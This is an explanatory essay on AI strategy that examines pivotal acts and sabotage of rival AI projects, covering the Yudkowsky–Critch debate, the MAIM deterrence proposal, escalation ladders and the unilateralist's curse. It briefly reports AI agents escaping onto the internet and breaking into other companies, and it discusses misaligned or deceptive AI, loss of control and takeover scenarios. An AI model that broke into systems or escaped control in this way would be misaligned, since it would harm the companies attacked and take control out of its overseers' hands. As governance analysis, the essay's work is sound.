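# What happens when a pivotal act or the sabotage of a rival AI project only partly succeeds

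## Plans that depend on one decisive move

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it, but several large AI companies are trying to, and governments have begun to consider what they would do if a rival built it first. Many proposals for managing the transition to superintelligence are gradual, such as testing, regulation, treaties and better security. A few depend on a single forceful move. In one, a developer uses its own advanced AI to stop every other AI project in the world. In another, a state wrecks a rival's project before the rival can finish it.

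A move meant to be decisive might only partly succeed. Someone might discover the saboteurs while they are still preparing, the strike might miss a site the attackers didn't know about, or the victim might repair the damage in eight months and carry on. The attacker would then face rivals that are still there and know what it tried to do.

The main reason to consider such a move is the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. The usual historical example is the United States just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, though its first few were probably not enough to dominate the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect superintelligence to give a much clearer lead. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new weapons faster than anyone could answer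 them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. They think the most likely route is an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors, during which a country that started a few months behind could fall too far behind to catch up.

A second fear is that a superintelligent system could be fatal whoever builds it, if nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its makers intended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats this loss of control as the default outcome. Someone with this fear has to stop every project, including their own, while a state worried about a rival's dominance has to stop only that rival.

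### The vocabulary

A pivotal act is a single large action, usually done with advanced AI, meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His usual example, which he repeats in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the specialised chips on which AI runs, wherever they are. He uses it to indicate how much power a pivotal act would take and says he does not advocate it.

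The term "pivotal act" originally covered any action that would make a large positive difference a billion years later. That could have included scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they could work on AI safety without hurry. But most people picked the term up from context and never read the definition, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, and in most arguments it now means forcibly stopping other AI projects.

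Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward a newer proposal, deterrence by sabotage. They describe a state of affairs called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. Such sabotage, called a maiming attack, can be covert, digital or physical. For example, an intelligence service could quietly corrupt a rival's training run, or an air force could bomb a data centre. A maiming attack needs only the ordinary tools of a capable state, whereas a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense needs an AI more capable than its users.

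Most maiming attacks would also be preventive attacks, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. Bombing a data centre because the models trained there might one day design better bombers would be preventive. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an assault that is about to come, such as bombing an airfield where enemy bombers are fuelling. The Royal Australian Air Force makes much the same distinction, based on whether the danger is clearly imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja write of "preemption", but compare AI sabotage with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The word fits only if a rival's bid for superintelligence already counts as an imminent threat to survival. They argue that it does, but a reader could easily mistake this substantive claim for a choice of vocabulary.

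An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe hostile steps, from spying to open war. Barnett and Scher sketch one for AI that starts with cyberattacks and tampering with models and goes up to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. They recommend ladders without large jumps in severity and with clear ways to de-escalate. An attack's severity matters a good deal when it fails. A government might respond to malware it discovers with a protest, but a missile strike is a military attack even if it hits an empty building.

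### All or nothing

A strategy is all-or-nothing when its benefits come only with full success but many of its downsides occur even if it fails. Pivotal acts are the clearest case. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five other actors will be able to as well. Suppose the leader destroys the hardware of four of them. If one misaligned superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, the remaining project leaves the world in about as much danger as before, though the attack may have delayed disaster by some months. The leader has also attacked four organisations, probably in several countries, and given the fifth a strong reason to hurry.

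That arithmetic depends on how dangerous the fifth project is. Someone who thinks alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) is easier than Yudkowsky does would see value in removing some reckless developers, since each removal slightly lowers the chance of disaster. The arithmetic also depends on nobody using the extra months.

Sabotage between states also has to pass a threshold to work. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), any plan to interdict AI projects has to assume that outsiders can monitor for some level of progress, that they can interrupt it, and that the interruption will forestall smarter-than-human systems. If the work moves to another building, the attacker has started a conflict and is no safer.

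Whether a plan is all-or-nothing depends on its purpose at least as much as on the weapon. A cyberattack that disables a rival's training cluster for three months has failed if the aim was to end the rival's programme, but has succeeded if the aim was to gain three months for negotiation.

Other strategies bring some benefit even if they are never finished, and more the further they get. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch contrasts a single pivotal act with a distributed process in which many states and companies each put part of a safer arrangement in place. His example is a far more secure internet combined with equipment that could shut down hardware running rogue AI. Critch concedes that coordinating so many parties would be harder than acting alone, and he does not predict success. Still, a half-finished version would presumably improve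 computer security somewhat without harming anyone who might then retaliate.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States invest in resilience and in ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than race to advanced AI or try to restrain it. A government that carried out half of this programme ought to be better protected than one that had done none.

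### Four ways to fall short

A partial attempt is a move that is discovered during preparation, fails midway, or succeeds only partly or briefly. These cases differ in how much the attacker has gained and how much the victim has learned.

The intention to carry out a pivotal act can become known before the means exist. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors one day has to hire people willing to do it, and people change jobs. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) argues that staff turnover alone would carry the news to other developers, who would become more frightened and take more risks. The laboratory would then face more dangerous competition, possibly years before it could act. A deterrent threat, by contrast, works only if rivals know about it. The deterring state must still hide its specific preparations, such as access to a rival's network, because the rival can close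 off that access once it finds out.

**The attempt fails midway.** Defenders catch the intruders before they have done any damage, or a government loses its nerve after the first step. The victim now has proof of an attack and still has its entire project, which is about the worst combination for the attacker. Pivotal acts carry an extra risk because the tool is an advanced AI. Critch warns that it could be deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners do not understand. If so, a botched operation might leave nobody in control of a system that can destroy hardware worldwide. The owners also could not rehearse. Yudkowsky writes that "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people will notice.

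**The attack destroys only part of the target.** This seems a likely result of a physical attack on a large country. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja instead emphasise that AI development is exposed, because the biggest data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily and the chip supply chain is fragile.

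The two claims are compatible. A state might well be able to destroy a few giant sites while many smaller ones survive, along with the staff, the algorithms and any stored copies of the models. The size of the setback depends on how much computing the victim needs for its next step. Barnett and Scher note that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, but that if the next step takes only a little more training of existing models, outsiders may struggle to get early warning of it or prevent it.

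**The attack succeeds, but its effect wears off.** Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which is a serious but temporary delay. The attacker could strike again, but Barnett and Scher suggest that the number of usable methods might fall towards zero as each side uses up its existing ones and strengthens its defences. Such an attack is not pivotal by Yudkowsky's standard, because someone else can still build the dangerous system a little later.

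### What the others do next

The targeted governments and companies can retaliate, speed up their own AI development, stop accepting that the attacker has any right to act, or do all three at once.

Retaliation between the United States and China, whether against the attacker's AI projects or other targets, carries a nuclear risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop it. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves. Barnett and Scher, who favour an internationally agreed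 halt, judge the risk of war to be high if states instead hold each other back by threatening sabotage, and low under a halt.

Racing means that the victim, or a third party watching, decides that finishing sooner is the safest course. It usually goes together with hardening, which means hiding, burying, dispersing or better securing a project to make it harder to attack. Hardening takes money and effort away from research, which Hendrycks and Khoja count as a gain for the side making the threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that once projects can resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles are left as a threat, and deterrence becomes dangerously unstable. Both points can hold, because hardening may slow a project this year and, a few years later, make it impossible to stop without a war.

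Loss of legitimacy is harder to observe. Other governments, the public or the attacker's own staff stop accepting that it had the right to act. This probably does more harm after a partial success than a complete one. An actor that has stopped only half its rivals needs allies, chip suppliers and inspectors to help it deal with the rest, whereas one that has stopped them all can manage without that acceptance for a while.

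Force need not be unilateral, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would also permit narrowly targeted airstrikes on a forbidden project. The parties would accept the terms beforehand, and strikes would be allowed only as a last resort after diplomacy had failed, and only until the threat was gone. Such a strike might do the same physical damage as a unilateral one, but the state that ordered it could cite the treaty as justification.

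### The case for partial sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even if sabotage does not prevent superintelligence. If a rival is determined to build it no matter what, low-level sabotage still shows that rival how strongly others object and that worse may follow. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, give the rival a reason to choose safer ones. It must pay for protection even if no attack ever comes. If it continues anyway, other states learn something about its intentions and can more easily justify sterner measures. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to gain some years in which states could move to a more stable arrangement that each side can verify.

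A delay can also be worthwhile if someone uses the time. Safety researchers might make progress, or diplomats might agree on inspections. Yudkowsky is sceptical even of voluntary restraint by every powerful actor, because he thinks it postpones the deadline without removing it. That is an objection to relying on delay as a complete solution, but it leaves open whether two more years are better than none, and what would be worth sacrificing to get them.

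The argument from signalling works only if the victim reads a limited attack as a warning, when it could equally be the start of a larger one, and only if backing down is better than being hit. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whose objection Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that backing down would be better, because a state that halts its AI development loses the programme, which is essentially what it would have lost in a maiming attack.

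## The dispute over unilateral pivotal acts

Deterrence by sabotage was proposed in 2025 as a strategy for states. People working on AI safety had already argued for years about a private version, in which one laboratory disables all the others. Two essays from 2022 framed the debate. In April, Critch published his objections to an argument he had heard from dozens of people. In June, Yudkowsky published his own case for a pivotal act.

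### Why Yudkowsky wanted one actor to stop the rest

Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* starts from a deadline, set by the spread of the ability to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects weaker and weaker actors to become able to do what only the leader could do before. Voluntary restraint would only postpone the deadline. Removing it would require stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

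Yudkowsky argues that building a modest, safe system is not enough, because it does nothing about the unsafe one that somebody else builds six months later. He thinks the first careful developer needs a system it can trust with a task large enough to stop everyone else.

He also says that no "pivotal weak act" exists, meaning that a weak AI could not stop all dangerous AI projects. If people could stop these projects with their own abilities, they could do it now, but they can't because other people of about equal ability don't want to be stopped. Anyone trying to stop them would therefore need an AI that can work out things people could not, and he argues that an AI that capable is dangerous to run. He says that popular measures, such as releasing a language model on Twitter to improve public debate, would be pleasant but would fail because every rival project would keep running.

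*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* gives a reason for defining the term so strictly. When someone shows that a project matters less than its supporters thought, the supporters are tempted to argue that it is still relevant because it contributes to some large pool of good things. For instance, a machine that could tell which mathematical statements are provable would advance mathematics, but that alone would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

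Yudkowsky calls "burn all GPUs" a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would need. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, many of which he thinks fail when one asks how they would help align a system able to shut down every GPU on Earth. He would not want an AI to attempt it, because an AI that hunted down chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to align. He chose an example he could truthfully disown, rather than a real plan he would have to defend, because every pivotal act he knew of was outside what people can respectably propose in public.

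He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk is reasonable only if every alternative almost certainly leads to extinction.

### Critch's case against the intention

Critch accepts much of this argument in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably end in disaster. He would rather say that "the world" lets them continue than that "the group" does.

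Critch rejects the next step, that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. This assumes that the developer has to do everything itself. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so nobody has to wait until the last minute and act alone.

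He thinks humanity should have some means of forcibly disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible state is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI developers planning and building it.

Critch's other argument is about the years when a laboratory intends to carry out a pivotal act but cannot yet do so. It must recruit people who will at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which then stop wanting to support them. As the staff grows and employees no longer all know one another, they begin to mistrust each other too, and a new recruit who voices ordinary doubts starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. Critch says only that such a group will get along badly and be hard to manage, but it will presumably also keep more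 secrets and hear fewer objections.

If the group acquires a powerful tool, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves or shut the group down, and that pressure would impair their judgement when they most need it.

The competitors have heard about the plan from former staff. They fear for their physical safety as well as their property, since an attack on machines might go wrong and hurt the people nearby. They also have more reason to race, because the winner will control the future and decide whose ideas about safety get tried.

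Critch offers no data for these predictions. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI laboratories to shut down their rivals by force, and others whose jokes about it were hard to distinguish from serious support. But he was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view, which meant there was no laboratory where the effects could be observed. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Companies already racing for money and prestige might not race much harder because one of them has alarming plans.

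### The replies

Several commenters thought Critch had mistaken pessimism for a fallacy. People who favour pivotal acts picture a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most institutions don't. Telling them that preventing it is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't make the United Nations care. One commenter on Critch's essay wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," but agreed with him that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm.

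Yudkowsky said that an emergency shutdown capability controlled by humanity sounded impossible in real life. He suggested that Critch first get a ban on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous), which he thought should be vastly simpler. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the work over many institutions. Yudkowsky complained in the comments that the proposal's vagueness made it sound gentler than it was, since somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

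The complaint is partly fair. Critch names a first step, showing evidence to outsiders, but does not explain how that would lead to a world where nobody can build dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's side has a similar gap, though, because he would not carry out his own best-known example of a pivotal act.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out that a "safer" action can mean one that is less likely to cause a bad outcome or one that is less likely to be followed by a bad outcome. When the US Food and Drug Administration held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented whatever harm those tests might have done, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Bensinger thought a laboratory that renounced pivotal acts might be safer in the first sense while leaving everyone in more danger. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless some act or process prevented it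 first. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he thought any unnecessary delay could be fatal.

Bensinger particularly disliked the idea of making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. If one proved necessary, he wanted people to have spent decades thinking about it beforehand, because a hastily improvised plan is more likely to end in disaster. This conflicts with Critch's worry about fear. Open discussion might reduce the chance of a botched attempt, but potential targets also learn from it what to expect.

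Later in 2022, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, responded to another objection, that a handful of people would be deciding everyone's future. He said they should end the immediate danger and leave the larger choices to humanity as a whole. That would make the act less of a power grab, although its targets would have only the attackers' promise that they would leave those choices to others.

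The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit questioned the term "pivotal act" itself, which he thought draws attention to sudden, powerful events and away from small changes that add up. He put the chance that an act planned as pivotal would be the solution at about 2 to 5%, and suggested that people who are nearly sure of doom will naturally favour gambles. Bensinger rejected the comparison with gambling and likened a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. His analogy makes a partial attempt look even worse, because it implies that an act that falls short doesn't solve the problem.

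Critch originally wrote of "legitimate" global regulation. A commenter objected that the word was a way of claiming status, and said the real issue was that other people would notice a laboratory trying to stop them and get angry. Critch agreed and changed the wording to refer to a broader base of consenting actors.

### Aligned AI and no pivotal act

Some commenters questioned a premise that Yudkowsky and Critch share, suggesting that if the first AGI is safe, perhaps the world can live with the others. The leading project could help produce vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacks people, and help rivals reach agreements. Its lead might also grow, since it could earn more and do research faster than anyone else.

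Bensinger answered that he expects ordinary consumers will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer, as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Having one well-behaved AGI does not prevent this, so he asks what would. His opponents reply that governments and large companies will still have far more powerful AI than individuals do, and can contain a dangerous system by exposing its plans and cutting off its resources.

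Which side is right depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If one home-made AI system can release a pathogen faster than a thousand better systems can respond, Bensinger is right to worry about proliferation. If an attacker also needs laboratories, money and human accomplices, the defenders have many chances to intervene. A cautious project may also lose its lead to less cautious ones, and would then be unable to protect anyone.

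Even if Bensinger is right, his argument requires an act with lasting effects, because a laboratory that burned every chip once would do nothing about home computers built twenty years later.

### Success that buys little time

If someone destroyed every advanced chip factory on Earth, other people would, within a generation, rebuild them or improve the algorithms until the surviving older chips were enough. Destroying the chips themselves would have the same weakness unless something prevented their replacement. Whoever carried out the act would have to keep watching and enforcing indefinitely, which starts to resemble a world government. Bensinger concedes the general point, saying that a pivotal act that merely delays doom has failed.

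A delay is worth more to people who expect extinction sooner. For someone who expects it in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would add five to twenty times the time left. Someone who expects to have twenty years anyway would gain only half as much again, though the act would cause the same destruction and make the same enemies.

A stranger argument assumes complete success, in which an AI permanently stops all rival projects and makes no technical mistakes. The people who control it may still face pressure within their own project to choose quickly what goals to give its far more powerful successor. In one version, they pick a method of combining everyone's wishes that has a flaw nobody notices. People live long and happy lives, and humanity dies out contentedly over a few dozen generations. The story is fanciful and assumes the internal pressure without arguing for it, but it distinguishes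 stopping competitors from having time to think, which the case for pivotal acts tends to treat as the same thing.

### When the act falls short

Critch's argument is strongest when rivals discover the plan during preparation, and practical obstacles make discovery likely. An AI might design new machines in an afternoon, but building them would still require factories, contractors, parts that take months to arrive, and technicians, who may tell others about the work. A government that learned of such a project on its territory would probably seize it.

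A more capable AI might shorten the preparations but would be more dangerous to use. One commenter on Critch's essay described a related trade-off, in which a plan with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. A laboratory that relies on a weaker, safer AI therefore needs more outside help, which means more people will know what it is doing.

Both men have reason to fear an attempt that fails midway. If the AI is misaligned, retaliation hardly matters, because everyone may be dead. If the AI behaves well but the operation fails for some ordinary reason, the consequences Critch describes follow, and rivals have evidence of the attempt rather than just rumours.

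An act that destroys only some of its targets gains little, as in the example of the five projects. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world in six months if nobody stopped it, and that stopping it might only leave an open-source group to do so six months after that.

The two positions are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Together they describe an all-or-nothing strategy that starts doing harm before anyone attempts it, so a plan with a modest chance of success is worse than either position alone implies.

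### Why the most optimistic actor moves first

When several laboratories are able to act, a further problem arises even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any single member can do something that affects everyone. Each member estimates how much good the action would do and goes ahead if the estimate is positive.

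Suppose five laboratories are considering a pivotal act that would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. They estimate its value at −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and +0.2. The average, −0.94, is close to the true value. But any of the laboratories can act alone, so the fifth's positive estimate is enough for the act to go ahead.

No actor in the model is selfish or biased towards action, and each actor's estimate equals the true value V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors (F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x), the chance that one actor wrongly sees a benefit is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%, and the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82%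 with ten.

The effect is probably worse for pivotal acts than the basic model suggests, because each laboratory must also estimate its own chance of success. The laboratory that most overrates its chance is also the most likely to try, so the attempts that take place will tend to be less likely to succeed than the laboratory believes.

Actors who understand the problem can correct for it by requiring a larger estimated benefit before they act. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. With four actors, the stricter rule cuts the chance that any of them carries out the harmful act described above from about 50% to 9%. An act with a true value of +1 would still go ahead about 94% of the time.

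*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* takes this correction further. A rational actor recognises that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint is evidence against acting. But if every actor held back whatever its own impression, their restraint would carry no information, and each would again have reason to trust its own judgement. In one stable solution, actors with a favourable impression go ahead only some of the time.

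Suppose fifteen actors each judge correctly 75% of the time whether an act is good or harmful, the two are equally likely beforehand, and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. If each actor follows its own impression, a harmful act has an almost 99% chance of being carried out. In the rational solution, each actor with a favourable impression acts with a probability of about 15%, which lowers that chance to about 43%. A majority vote lowers it to less than 2%, but rivals planning secret attacks on one another can't realistically hold one.

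The model also assumes that laboratories make independent errors. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so their errors are not independent, and adding more laboratories makes less difference than the formula implies. Nor does the model account for who acts, which Critch considers very important.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that mavericks whom most contemporaries opposed have often brought progress, citing Galileo's astronomy and Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. But both men released information, and other people could check Galileo's claims and reject them if they were wrong. A case from Bostrom and colleagues is a closer parallel to a pivotal act. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had decided to tell nobody that a uranium bomb might be possible. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and confided in colleagues,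 which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The curse also applies in the reverse case, where any one member of a group can spoil something that needs everyone's cooperation. A voluntary pause on AGI is an example, because the developer most confident of its own safety can end the pause for everyone. The same model therefore supports both Yudkowsky's fear of the next laboratory to build AGI and Critch's fear of the laboratory that appoints itself to stop the others.

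### From a single act to an agreed halt

Yudkowsky has since directed his public proposals at governments. In 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The moratorium roughly matches the complete halt he described in 2022 as the only kind of restraint that would remove the deadline. He wrote that if the United States went first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

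The change also follows from his pessimism about alignment. An AI-powered pivotal act requires an AI that its makers can trust with enormous power. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. On that view, nobody has an AI safe enough to carry out the act. It also argues that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still prevent extinction.

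Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). MIRI has since promoted a sample treaty for a global halt on frontier AI development, to show that one is possible. MIRI reports in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) that every governance scenario it analysed except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

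*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since the book came out, in which Anthropic's Mythos model reached the hacking ability of a nation-state and OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into other companies. Critch expected startling capabilities like these to win over outsiders before AGI arrived. They have had some effect on the debate, and a member of Congress held up the book in the chamber in January, but governments have not agreed to a halt. The commenter's complaint that "humanity should do X" is not a plan now applies to Yudkowsky's side as well. The treaty's drafters think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

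## Deterrence by sabotage and its critics

Much of the appeal of deterrence by sabotage is that it requires only that governments fear one another, not that they want a treaty for a global halt. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the idea and also recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

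### Why a rival would attack

Suppose the Chinese government sees an American project approaching superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may gain a lead that China can never close. Hendrycks and colleagues think either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so its leaders would not need to know which was coming before deciding to act. The same reasoning applies to an American government watching a Chinese project.

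Promises of good behaviour would probably not help much. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure China by training its AIs to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such tight constraints, and finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind a country once it was too strong for others to pressure. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have reason to fear an intelligence recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

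The MAIM paper describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, which shows a state how far its rival has got. The next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The most severe step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of the proposal, says such a ladder gives the victim chances to back down and lets an attacker who is unsure whether a mild method will work find out before trying a harsher one. But he points out that the top rung is a different kind of threat. Attacking the AI project itself is deterrence by denial, which works by convincing a rival that the project will fail. Attacking ports or power stations is deterrence by punishment, which works by making the rival worse off even if the project succeeds. Strategists often consider denial more stable, provided that it is credible.

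### The default, and how to make it safer

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that the great powers are already in this situation whether or not any government adopts it as a policy. Anyone seeking a monopoly on advanced AI has to assume that competitors will disable the project before it is complete, because they have both the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They also think a head of government doesn't need to specially approve the groundwork for sabotage, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on it.

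The default could easily go wrong, so the paper also recommends measures to steady it, which in their simplest form need no treaty. Governments should make their escalation ladders clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should have data centres built in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people, and should not bury or fortify them in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. They should discuss which activities they consider intolerable, and eventually let others verify what they are doing, for example through AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

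This is strange advice for a government, since it amounts to leaving a very expensive national asset easy for an enemy to wreck. It has a precedent in nuclear arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike. But each still had thousands of weapons to answer an attack with. A country that left its AI projects exposed would be relying on its ability to do the same damage to its rival's, which is worth less to the side that is ahead.

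### A forecast and a piece of advice

The proposal combines a forecast that states will sabotage threatening AI projects with advice that they prepare to carry out such sabotage and keep their own projects vulnerable to it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was offering a forecast or advice. A commenter defending the paper under their article conceded that this could have been clearer. Delaney concluded in a later review of the debate that the paper defends both. The paper certainly includes the advice, since the Center for AI Safety promotes it with the statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action."

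Either the forecast or the advice could be right without the other. Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with China as the attacker for simplicity. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, it must then attack hard enough to delay American development by at least six months, and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the chance of all three at about one in four.

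Deterrence by sabotage could fail at the first step for several reasons. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them slower to attack. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the MAIM paper as an example of the hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, if states had such strong reasons to interfere, none was yet going beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage AI projects.

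Judging the advice means comparing outcomes that people value very differently. In Delaney's comparison, sabotage might lead to a nuclear war, or to a negotiated slowdown that gives researchers more time to solve alignment, after which China and the United States share the future. Without sabotage, the United States might race ahead, which would leave less time for alignment and, if all goes well, produce an American-dominated world. People could accept some risk of war to get a long pause if they think alignment is nearly impossible without one, but not if they expect alignment to go fairly well.

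The distinction affects how well the replies to critics work. When critics warn that MAIM would cause early or mistaken attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja often answer that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They even expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to consider preventive war if those countries lose hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. If the forecast is right, their answer is good, because the only choice is between orderly and disorderly sabotage. If states would otherwise do little, teaching them to see a large training run as a threat to their survival adds to the danger.

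### Why back down?

Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that halting an AI programme is about as bad for a state as losing it to an attack. If so, a determined government might carry on and hope for the best.

Abecassis, in MIRI's critique, doubts that the government would even lose the programme. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they have a good chance of noticing interference and can go back to an earlier copy. A cyberattack that damages hardware would have to work on different kinds of chips run by different organisations, and its victims could switch off the power before it spread. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. It would also be hard to hit enough of the targets with missiles. He therefore expects sabotage to delay a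 project without stopping it, and a delay seems a weak threat against leaders who think they are competing for permanent security. The attacker would also need to threaten punishment, which he thinks carries the greatest risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is useful even against a rival who will not give up. They also reply that they do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the response they describe. That is a guess about how much risk leaders would accept, but Abecassis gives it some support. He writes that leaders are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even when the possible prize seems to justify the gamble. However, he thinks fear of a rival could just as easily make them reckless.

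The RAND objection also assumes that backing down means giving up the whole programme. A country that gave up only an intelligence recursion, the target of MAIM's most serious threats, would keep its data centres, its commercial products and most of its research. It might also get something in return if it backed down before being attacked. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would be willing to limit its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown.

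It is unclear whether anyone can give up using AI to automate AI research while still developing other AI capabilities. As MIRI points out in its critique, AI abilities advance together, so a company training a better programmer is also training a better AI researcher, even if it doesn't intend to. If the threat of sabotage effectively covers every ambitious model, the RAND critics are right about what a state would lose by backing down.

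### Attacks on poor evidence

A state might also attack because it has misjudged its rival's progress. An analyst can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are doing. Rendall and colleagues note that even existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

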